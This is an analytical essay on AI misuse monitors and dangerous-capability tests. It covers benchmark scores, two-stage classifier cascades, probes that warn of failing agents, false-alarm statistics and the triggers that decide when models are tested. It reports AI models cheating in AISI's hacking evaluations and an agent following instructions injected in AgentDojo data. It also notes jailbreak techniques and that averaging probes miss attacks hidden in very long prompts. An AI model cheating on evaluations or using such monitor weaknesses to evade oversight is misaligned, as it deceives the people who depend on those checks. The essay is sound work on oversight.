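In early 2025, general language models given a plain prompt did better than specialised misuse detectors. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared six general models with five specialised detectors on a benchmark called BELLS, which has 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, plus more than 5,000 jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts rewritten to get past a model's safeguards, for example by wrapping the request in a story, encoding it or spelling it backwards. The general models received a short instruction to answer 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one.

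The BELLS score is

¼ × recall on jailbreaks + ¼ × recall on direct requests + ½ × (1 − false-alarm rate).

The table shows all five specialised detectors and three of the general models, including the best and the worst. Its column labels follow the *BELLS Leaderboard* from CeSIA, the French AI safety centre which developed the benchmark, because the paper's table swaps the two kinds of recall.

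| System | Type | Recall, jailbreaks | Recall, direct requests | False-alarm rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Mistral Large | General | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | Specialised | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera | Specialised | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
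| LLM Guard | Specialised | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | Specialised | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

All six general models scored higher than all five specialised detectors, though Mistral Large's lead over NeMo is far too small to matter. NeMo also relies on a general model, since it sends an elaborate prompt to GPT-3.5.

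These scores look better than they are, because flagging everything, flagging nothing and flagging at random all score 0.5. The formula is equivalent to 0.5 plus half of Peirce's score, which is zero for all three rules. (The paper gives 0.66 for flagging everything, which does not follow from its formula.) Prompt Guard's 0.646 is therefore less than a third of the way from 0.5 to a perfect score of 1.

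A rule that flags every prompt that looks like a jailbreak, whatever the prompt asks for, would be harder to beat. If the rule recognised every jailbreak, it would score 0.75, higher than three of the five specialised detectors. LLM Guard seems to work much like this. According to CeSIA, it flagged 80% of harmless prompts in jailbreak form, about the same as its recall on harmful ones. The BELLS score leaves out these harmless jailbreaks, which is partly justified because ordinary users seldom write jailbreaks. But people who write fiction send long, convoluted prompts, and a detector that reacts only to the form will flag them.

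The harmless prompts that do count are probably too easy, such as questions about what to do after a snake bite and whether it is nicer to watch films at home. A better test would include innocent questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how hackers carried out a well-known data breach. Kramár, Engels and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Flash with a plain prompt flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. GPT-4's 1.5% on BELLS would probably have been higher with prompts like these. GPT-4 also did the first round of labelling for BELLS, which Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge may have given it a slight advantage.

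Even a false alarm rate of 1.5% would be too high for a large service. If 100 of a million messages were harmful, a monitor with GPT-4's figures would catch 87 of them and flag about 15,000 harmless ones, a precision of 0.6%. The models compared here are also long out of date. Anyone selling a misuse detector should still first compare it with a plain prompt, which takes an afternoon to set up.

### Two-stage monitors

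In a cascade, a first monitor that uses little compute screens all traffic, and a second monitor that uses more compute examines only what the first one flags. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems that Anthropic built to stop its model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid people to attack each system and counted serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

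| System | Compute (first system = 100) | Share of traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade with a small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a linear probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

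In the third system, the small classifier used about 77% of the computing power because it had to process everything. Replacing it with a probe removed nearly all of that computation. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a specialised chip for language models, reports Anthropic's estimate that such a system adds about 1% to the computing power needed to serve a model.

The last column is weaker evidence than the cost figures. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 weaknesses on average, so finding one is little evidence of which cascade is more secure. The refusal figures include correct refusals as well as false alarms. In the last system's trial, the monitor ran in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

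The probe in that system flagged 5.5% of traffic. The automatic alarm for this cascade would refuse everything the probe flags, or 55,000 exchanges in a million, while the full cascade refuses 500. A second stage that discards flagged cases can't catch anything the first stage missed; it can only remove false alarms, and perhaps some true ones. If, in a million exchanges, it lets through one dangerous exchange that the probe flagged, the cascade is better than the automatic alarm only if that exchange does less harm than about 54,500 needless refusals. A question about household chemicals easily meets that condition, but a workable recipe for a pandemic may not.

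Another baseline that adds no computation is to drop the second stage and raise the probe's threshold until the probe alone flags few enough exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues tested something close to this on about 7,000 recorded attacks, with every monitor set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary chats. The probe alone let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, slightly more than the separate classifier did. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

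Cunningham and colleagues also describe a cascade at OpenAI in which the first stage only checks whether a conversation is about biology. This check is close to a keyword filter, and automatically refusing every conversation it flags would mean refusing every student who asks about biology.

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds to detect hacking requests. A probe clears cases with low scores and flags those with high scores, and a prompted Gemini model classifies the rest. The cascade sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made slightly fewer errors than Flash did when it classified every case, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Some simpler probes failed badly on long prompts. One that averaged its score over the whole text missed 99% of attacks hidden in prompts of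 up to about a million tokens, because a few harmful lines hardly change the average.

Kramár and colleagues' error measure weights the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare. If one message in 10,000 were an attack, those weights would make one missed attack as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. They do not report an error for the never-alarm rule, but with the weights they list, it would be about 19% on their test data. Their best monitors had errors of 2% to 3%. Two of the probe variants, with errors of 22% and 38%, did worse than the never-alarm rule because they flagged 44% and 82% of long harmless prompts.

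Untrained rules can also be useful inside a cascade. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tests language models that sort web requests into attacks and normal traffic, and allows them to escalate about 5% of harmless requests. Running a fast model called Jev on ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year. A first stage that passes on only a fifth of the traffic should cut this to around $19,000 if the first stage costs little. The table shows how many path traversal attacks each arrangement caught. In these attacks, an attacker tries to reach files outside the permitted folder. The trained monitors saw no path traversal attacks in training.

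| First stage | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| None (Jev reads everything) | 99% |
| Hand-written rules, no training on attacks | 97% |
| ModernBERT, a trained language model | 79% |
| Trained model based on short character sequences | 19% |

The trained first stages had learned to recognize other attacks, which helped less with a new family of attacks. The hand-written rules were weaker on recently discovered exploits, of which the cascade caught 73% and Jev alone caught 98%. Whether saving about $74,000 a year justifies the lower detection rate depends on how much a successful break-in would cost.

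Neither Anthropic's nor Google DeepMind's paper reports how a keyword filter or a constant rule would score on the same tests. System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, would be a natural place for these scores, but it is unclear whether any includes them. The overview of monitoring at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *Exstill* mentions none.

### Alarms that come too late

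A monitor meant to stop a failing model has to be timely as well as correct, while one that blocks requests only has to be correct. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, November 2026) introduced PREWARN, a test of whether a monitor raises the alarm in time. It applies to any failure that begins at a particular token, called the onset. The researchers tried it on repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop until it runs out of tokens. This is a malfunction rather than misuse, and most of the harm is wasted time and computing power. But a careful reader can usually mark where the loop begins, which is harder to do for most kinds of misuse.

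In PREWARN, the tester first sets each monitor's threshold on one set of replies to keep false alarms within a budget, here 5% of healthy replies. The tester then runs the monitor on new replies with the same threshold and checks whether its first alarm came before or after the onset. Point adjustment, which inflated scores in anomaly detection, does not account for this difference.

De Negri and colleagues collected ten replies to each of 3,630 prompts from each of three open models, Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and limited each reply to 4,096 tokens. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, labeled the loops, and people checked its labels on the test replies. The main test had about 3,650 replies per model, of which 116 were loops for Apertus, 284 for Llama and 315 for Mistral.

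They compared linear probes with six untrained rules:

- a length rule, which raises an alarm on the last token when a reply reaches the limit
- a count of how often the latest phrase has already occurred
- two measures of how much of the recent text repeats earlier text
- two measures of the model's confidence, which rises once it is in a loop.

The "frozen" probes in the next table read the activations of the unmodified model. The "adapted" probes read those of a copy partly retrained to make its activations more informative, which requires extra computing for every reply. The early-warning figures are shares of only the loops that the monitor detected.

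| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, length rule | 0.9990 | 0.9988 | 0.9995 |
| AUROC, frozen probe | 0.9994 | 0.9986 | 0.9916 |
| First alarm before the loop: | | | |
| Length rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Best untrained rule | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Frozen probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Adapted probe | 72% | 58% | 39% |
| Median first alarm, frozen probe | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

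The length rule has an almost perfect AUROC because every looping reply reaches the token limit and very few healthy replies do. But it raises its alarm only after the last token has been generated, so it can never prevent anything. Epic's sepsis model had a similar advantage when its AUROC included scores from after doctors had begun treatment.

AUROC is a poor guide even for choosing between probes. De Negri and colleagues trained probes on nearly every layer of Apertus. All the probes had an AUROC above 0.96, but the share of tokens they flagged just before a loop was seven times higher for the best layer than for the worst.

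When all loops are counted, one of the repetition measures is a much better baseline than random alarms. It gave early warning of 27% of loops for Apertus, 36% for Llama and 20% for Mistral, compared with about 8%, 10% and 6% for random alarms. On Mistral, the frozen probe was only slightly better, at 26%. De Negri and colleagues conclude that no untrained rule warns much more often than random alarms, but this is true only among the loops each rule detects, and random alarms detected only about a third of the loops at this budget.

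The comparison omits a more obvious rule, which is to raise an alarm whenever a reply gets unusually long. The length rule it includes waits for the last token, but a user could set a lower limit. Judging by the published figures, half of the loops on Apertus began after about token 820. An alarm at that point would catch every loop, and would come before the loop began in half of the cases, without any probe. Whether it would stay within the 5% budget depends on how many healthy replies are longer than 820 tokens. This matters because De Negri and colleagues found that loops on Apertus and Llama usually begin after a typical healthy reply has ended, and they suspect that the probes partly respond to length.

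The frozen probes also did worse on prompts from two sources left out of the training data. The share of detected loops with an early warning fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. The adapted probes did better, and on Apertus they gave warnings before almost all of the 24 loops in this part of the test.

Timing matters even more for agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI checks all tool use by GPT-6 Astra outside the company for signs of misaligned behaviour, and that these checks take significant computing power. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to use the record of an agent's run so far to predict whether it would fail. They trained their monitor on finished runs, labelled only as successes or failures, from four benchmarks covering web browsing, customer service and work at a computer terminal.

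The nominal false-alarm budget was 10% of successful runs. PrefixGuard caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Two older methods caught 81% or more on three of the four benchmarks, but usually just before the run ended, when an alarm would have been of little use to an operator. The average lead was 0.03 to 0.12 for the older methods and 0.15 to 0.39 for PrefixGuard, on a scale where a value near 0 means an alarm at the very end.

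Huang and colleagues used a plain prompt to have DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge a sample of 200 unfinished runs. It was far worse than PrefixGuard at ranking failing runs above safe ones, and it needed one model call per step. Recognising a harmful question is apparently much easier for a general model than predicting that an agent will fail within three steps.

Most of PrefixGuard's lead over the older methods came from reading fuller records of each step and learning from the final outcomes. A simpler version that didn't sort actions into categories ranked runs slightly better. The baselines do not include a rule such as "raise an alarm after 30 steps" or "after the second error message". An agent in trouble may well take longer and see more errors, so such rules could be hard to beat.

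### Ten chances to raise a false alarm

A false-alarm budget also has to specify whether it applies to each check or to the whole task, because a monitor that checks each step of an agent's work has many chances to interrupt the same task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm as 1 − (1 − p)^n, for n independent checks with a false-alarm rate of p per check. The same formula applies to the alarm-raising monkey in anomaly detection.

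| Checks per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks interrupted, at 5% per check | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

Real checks are rarely independent, because an odd but harmless task is likely to look odd at every step. The true figure is between p and n × p. The same applies to frequent chatbot users. If a monitor refuses 0.05% of harmless messages and the refusals are independent, someone who sends 1,000 messages a month has a 39% chance of at least one refusal. In practice, the refusals probably fall mostly on biologists and security researchers.

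Gao tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent reads. The agent, a Qwen model, attempted each task ten times, and each probe predicted whether the agent would follow the attacker's instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set in advance to allow a 5% false-alarm rate, it missed all 38 tasks in which the agent did something unsafe. It also raised no false alarms, so it behaved exactly like the never-alarm rule.

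The AUROC can be this high and the result this bad because the false-alarm budget applies to whole tasks, and a few unusual harmless tasks determine the threshold. Gao set the threshold using 100 harmless tasks and wanted 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate was below 5%, so the threshold had to be the second-highest of the 100 scores. If just two harmless tasks score very high, the threshold ends up above the scores of nearly all unsafe tasks too. Those two tasks hardly change the AUROC, because it averages over all pairs of harmless and unsafe cases.

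The result is less damaging than it seems because Gao had designated this probe as secondary beforehand, and there were only 38 unsafe tasks, fewer than the study's minimum of 40. The main probe had an AUROC of 0.80 and detected 2 of the 38 unsafe tasks.

The thresholds did not carry over well to new tasks. Those meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced false alarms on 19% to 20% of the 75 tasks with at least one safe attempt. Rates this high would be very unlikely if the new tasks resembled those used to set the thresholds.

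Certifying a false-alarm limit requires a minimum number of harmless cases, however good the monitor is. Suppose the tester sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. If more than 5% of all harmless cases scored above it, the chance that none of the m did would be less than 0.95^m. This drops below 5% when m reaches 59, so a tester needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident of a 5% limit. A 10% limit requires 29, a 1% limit requires 299, and a limit of 0.05%, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's cascade refuses, requires almost 6,000. Ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten independent cases.

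Another of Gao's tests, on agents that use business software, had only 23 harmless cases for setting the threshold. Gao's procedure then raised no alarms, and Gao did not count the lack of false alarms as a success.

Gao also asks for a fair comparator, one that sees the same information as the probe at the same moment. The activations are computed from the text, so a good enough reader of the text could work out everything they contain. A probe that beats a weak text filter may therefore show only that the filter was weak. On AgentDojo, the comparator combined word counts, tool names and three questions to a larger model. At the 5% budget, the comparator and the main probe each caught 2 of the 38 unsafe tasks, but the comparator raised two false alarms and the probe raised none. At the 10% budget, the comparator caught 58% of the unsafe tasks and the probe 53%.

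Activations were more useful in a test of detecting messages about high-stakes situations, such as medical emergencies. A filter based on word counts caught 38% of these messages at the 5% budget, and adding activations raised this to 64%. The AUROC rose only from 0.94 to 0.96, so that figure alone would have made the probe look barely useful. However, the word-count filter is a much weaker baseline than the one for AgentDojo, and a larger model that read the messages might have done as well without activations.

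### How common is misuse?

AI companies report examples and trends of misuse, but they do not appear to publish what share of their traffic is misuse. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, points out that Anthropic can only observe misuse of its own models. Skilled attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched, so such reports probably understate skilled attackers' activity.

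Nobody outside the companies can calculate the precision of their monitors without a base rate, but the refusal rate gives an upper limit for any assumed base rate. A monitor that refuses 0.05% of traffic raises 500 alarms per million exchanges. If 100 of the million are dangerous, its precision is at most 20%. If only one is dangerous, its precision is at most 0.2%, and at least 499 of the 500 refusals are mistakes. That many mistakes may still be acceptable to prevent the use of weapons that could kill thousands of people, but would not be to prevent petty fraud.

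The base rate may be changing, at least for cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency links the rise to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It says the attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, but faster and at lower cost.

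When misuse is more common, every alarm rule becomes more precise, and the rules that raise many alarms benefit most. In the invented example of the online service, the detector was the cheapest choice when a missed session cost between 21 and 350 times as much as a review. If the number of harmful sessions doubles to 40 and the recall and false-alarm rates stay the same, that range becomes 11 to 176. A company that estimates a missed session costs as much as 200 reviews should then switch from the detector to the keyword list, which catches more harmful sessions. Reviewing everything becomes worthwhile when a missed session costs as much as about 12,400 reviews, down from 24,750.

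It is unclear how far this applies to the companies' own monitors, because the agency's warning, as Martin reports it, gives no figures. Resold access still runs through the developer's servers, where a monitor can check the requests, although one account may mix many customers. Open models can run on the attacker's own computers, where no company monitors them. The part of the rise that comes from open models therefore increases the base rate in the networks under attack. In Axelsson's example, doubling the number of intrusions would raise precision from 17% to 29% for a detector with perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, with no improvement in the detector.

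## Tests for dangerous capabilities, 2023 to 2026

Before a model is released, dangerous-capability tests measure what it could help people do. They are meant to give an earlier warning than monitors, which track what people do with the model. A tester might ask the model to find the mistake in a failed virology experiment or have it attack a simulated company network. Each case to be judged is a whole model rather than a message, and acting on an alarm means adding safeguards, delaying the release or halting further training.

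In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed that developers decide in advance which capabilities would be too risky without more protection. The leading companies have since written such policies, usually with thresholds stated in words. Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic scientific education who want to make or use them. Nobody can safely test that directly, so testers use stand-in tasks, and deciding whether a high score means the model has crossed the threshold takes judgement.

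### Compute, new releases and benchmark scores

Thorough tests need experts and time, so lawmakers and developers use easy-to-check triggers to decide which models deserve attention. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the developer can contest this. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets its limit ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Crossing either limit gives the developer extra duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, but does not prove that the model is dangerous.

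Another trigger is simply the release of a new top model. A third is a score on a general benchmark, which costs little to run. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the leaders, combines several triggers. The developer has to start thorough testing as soon as a model

- reaches a set score on any one of several general benchmarks, such as exam questions or programming tasks,
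- reaches a set score on a cheap benchmark related to a hazard, or
- has had special training on chemical or biological data.

After that, the developer repeats the thorough tests for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. The six-month limit accounts for the improvements people keep finding after a model is trained, which a compute trigger would miss.

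METR leaves the trigger scores blank but advises setting them low. For example, human experts score 79% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols and GPT-4o scored 57%, so the trigger score for that test should be well below 57%.

The trigger in this template leads to a test, much like the first stage of a two-stage monitor. If the test can't provide reasonably strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, the developer has to add safeguards or stop. Under the automatic alarm, every model that trips the trigger counts as dangerous without being tested.

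An alarm's trigger has to be a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a provider that runs public biology and hacking benchmarks first and in-depth tests later, but doesn't name any score that would set off safeguards. The review gives the provider 10% for this part of its policy. Outsiders can't check an alarm like that, just as seismologists couldn't check the VAN group's earthquake predictions while their tolerances kept changing.

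### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic came close to using an automatic alarm in May 2025. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to give its next top model stronger protections, called ASL-3, even if it had not yet determined they were needed. These protections include classifiers that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

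That next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, so it released the model with them and kept testing. If the tests turned out well, Anthropic might return the model to the older standard, ASL-2.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation as Opus 4, under ASL-2 because its gains on the same tasks were more modest. Anthropic therefore applied the stricter safeguards automatically only to its new top model, and still used tests to choose safeguards for the others. Based on tests, it also concluded that Opus 4 did not need the even stricter ASL-4.

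OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates it "High" for biological and chemical risk, a rating meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence of this. The test results were mixed:

- On 350 questions about failed virology experiments, the model scored no higher than earlier ones, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
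- It was the best model yet at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but was still below the median expert.
- On ten very hard biology questions chosen because they required a thorough literature search, it got 4 right, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3.
- Experts who tried it for several hours were impressed by its knowledge, but found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

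OpenAI argued that earlier models had already been close to the threshold and that small steps add up. This is a good reason not to judge each model only against the one before it. If every model is slightly more capable than the last, no single comparison looks alarming, but eventually a model crosses the threshold.

OpenAI used nearly the same wording when it rated the reasoning model of GPT-5 as High. It went further on hacking that December, writing in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach" the High level. This made the release of a new model very nearly the trigger. OpenAI took this approach because models were improving quickly. Scores on a common type of hacking puzzle had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

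### For and against acting early

Anthropic argues for acting early because tests take longer the closer a model is to the threshold, and because a company needs practice with its safeguards before it depends on them. NTI's *Risky Business* presents the rating of ChatGPT agent as an example for other developers. A team about to launch a product has a strong motive to explain away a worrying test result, and it can do so less easily if it fixed the rule beforehand.

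The objections are about cost, delay and meaning. Classifiers need computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. Anthropic expected both problems to be moderate. Running the classifiers has since become much cheaper because a probe now does most of the screening, which strengthens the case for the automatic alarm. But some alarms have far more disruptive consequences. Under METR's template, a developer has to halt development of its most advanced models if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's capabilities. Restrictions on hacking also affect defenders, who need much the same knowledge as attackers.

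An alarm that goes off for every model also can't show which model is worse. One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on an effective altruism forum, was unsure how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic merely treated as if it had. Outsiders who can't tell the difference can't learn much from the ASL-3 label.

I would not give this last objection much weight when the safeguards run automatically. Axelsson worried about security officers who stop reading alarms that are mostly false, but a classifier works equally well whether or not anyone believes its labels. The objection is more serious when people have to respond to the alarm, for instance by deciding whether to halt training.

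### How much a test adds

A specialised test is worth running only if it distinguishes between models that the trigger puts in the same group. If scores on hazard tests follow general ability, a general benchmark that is easier to run would work almost as well.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability. They combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, using the weights that best captured how the models differed. The score accounted for 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then calculated each safety benchmark's rank correlation with this score and with training compute. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

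About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability and compute. One meant to measure how well a model's answers suit human preferences had a correlation of 0.79 with capability and 0.80 with compute, while the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. On weapons, however, models became less safe as they became more capable. This supports using a general trigger for this hazard, since it means that general ability is a fair guide to it.

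Those models are now very old, but newer data support using release date as a trigger for general ability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models, but does not measure hazards separately.

Correlations like these make triggers look better than they are. Height follows age closely among all the children in a school, but much less closely within one class. The 26 chat models ranged from tiny ones to the best open models of their day, and the 757 include years of outdated ones. The models that trip a trigger are more like one class, since they are all recent and capable, and the question is which of them are dangerous. A correlation of 0.88 over the whole range is compatible with almost no correlation within that group.

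*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models act unsafely and found that this had little connection with their general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in the comparison, was among the worst, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly capable, did much better than most. Neither compute nor a general benchmark can therefore replace a test of this kind.

### A simulated network that one model could not break into

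The clearest recent evidence that a specialised test can distinguish between new models comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has modern security controls and, unlike AISI's earlier simulations, no planted way in. A model starts without login details and must obtain the encoded password of the main administrator account in the research section.

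AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. The number of runs in the table comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
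|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

OpenAI released all three between July and November 2026, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). A rule that flags every new model would put them in the same group. A general benchmark could separate them if its trigger score fell between Sol's and Astra's scores, but nobody would have known in advance where to set it.

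The gap also appears outside this network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Both models solved some of these challenges, whereas on Zero Energy the difference was all or nothing.

In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. A Critical model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a general goal. OpenAI put Astra under stricter safeguards before it had proof, relying on preliminary tests to distinguish it from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. A rule that raised an alarm at every new release would have put Sol under the stricter safeguards as well.

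The attack was easier because a setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, no security team was watching, and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. These are good reasons to doubt that Astra could break into a well-defended company. They matter less for comparing the models, since the setup error presumably helped Sol as much as the others.

Sol's failure is harder to interpret. AISI noted that Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or another setup, in which case the test missed a dangerous model. This is a common problem. When Claude Mythos Preview failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment, AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial ones. On AISI's simulated networks, the model's results were still improving when it reached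 the limit of 100 million tokens. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. AISI has found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and a model that cheats can get a high score without having the skill.

Zero Energy may not be useful for long. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Now that two models solve it every time, most stronger models probably will too. The test would then raise an alarm for nearly every new top model, and an automatic alarm could do that without any testing. AISI fears that models may overtake its next simulations before they are finished.

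### Twelve models

Suppose that 12 models trip a trigger and 3 of them are dangerous. A test has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. Safeguards cost C per model, each test costs 0.05C, and each dangerous model released without safeguards costs L on average. Assume again that safeguards fully prevent the loss. (The figures are invented.)

On average, the test flags 2.7 of the 3 dangerous models and 2.7 of the 9 harmless ones. The costs are:

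- no safeguards: 3L
- safeguards for all 12: 12C
- testing, with safeguards for the flagged models: 0.6C for the tests + 5.4C for safeguards + 0.3L for misses = 6C + 0.3L.

Testing is cheaper than safeguarding all 12 models if 6C + 0.3L < 12C, or L < 20C. It is cheaper than doing nothing if L is above about 2.2C.

| Loss per miss (L) | No safeguards | Test first | Safeguard all | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
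| 1C | 3C | 6.3C | 12C | No safeguards |
| 5C | 15C | 7.5C | 12C | Test first |
| 20C | 60C | 12C | 12C | Tie |
| 100C | 300C | 36C | 12C | Safeguard all |

The test catches twice as many dangerous models as chance would. A semi-automatic alarm that picked 5.4 of the 12 models at random would include 1.35 dangerous ones on average. Even so, a developer that fears a large loss should ignore the test and protect every model.

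Suppose safeguards cost $10 million per model, so 20C is $200 million. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards created a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic costing $1 trillion, L would be $1 billion, or 100C, and the automatic alarm would be far better. If the danger were a wave of fraud costing $50 million, L would be 5C, and testing would be better.

Making the test free would raise the limit only from 20C to 22C. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 24.5C. Raising recall from 90% to 99% would raise it to about 190C, because misses make testing expensive when L is large. A tester who wants to beat the automatic alarm should therefore set a low alarm threshold and accept more false alarms.

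With Opus 4, Anthropic put the safeguards on first and might remove them later. This avoids a long wait before release and keeps models protected during testing, but it does not make a clean result more trustworthy. The test clears 6.6 models on average, of which 0.3, or 4.5%, are dangerous. By the cost-loss rule, the developer should remove the safeguards only if C is more than 4.5% of L, that is, if L is below 22C.

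### How many models are dangerous?

The example took the base rate as given, at 3 in 12. The choice between testing and the automatic alarm depends heavily on it.

| Dangerous models among the 12 | Testing is cheapest when L is between |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3C and 72C |
| 3 | 2.2C and 20C |
| 6 | 1.4C and 7C |

In practice this number is poorly known. Axelsson could count millions of log records, but only a few developers train models near the dangerous thresholds, and each releases a handful a year. Even if 3 of 12 models were known for certain to be dangerous, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 5% to 57%. At the low end, testing would beat the automatic alarm as long as L was below about 110C, and at the high end only if L was below about 5C.

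Finding no dangerous model at all is less reassuring than it sounds. As when certifying a monitor's false-alarm limit, one looks for the highest share p of dangerous models at which n harmless ones in a row would still have a 5% chance. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer for large n is roughly

p = 3/n.

After 12 harmless models, the rule gives a limit of 25% (the exact figure is 22%). Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 harmless models in a row.

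Recall is even harder to establish, because only dangerous models count towards it. A test that caught all three dangerous models could still have a true recall as low as 37%. Showing with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90% takes 29 dangerous models without a miss. More runs of the same model do not help much. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes show that it can solve Zero Energy at least 78% of the time, but it still counts as only one model when estimating the base rate. Even separate models are not fully independent, since a company tends to train its models in similar ways.

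All of these calculations also depend on somebody eventually finding out which models were dangerous. An earthquake forecast can be checked against whether an earthquake happened, but when Anthropic released Opus 4, it still had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. After release, the safeguards make it hard to tell whether the model was dangerous. If nobody builds a weapon with the model's help, the safeguards may have worked, the model may have been harmless, or nobody may have tried.

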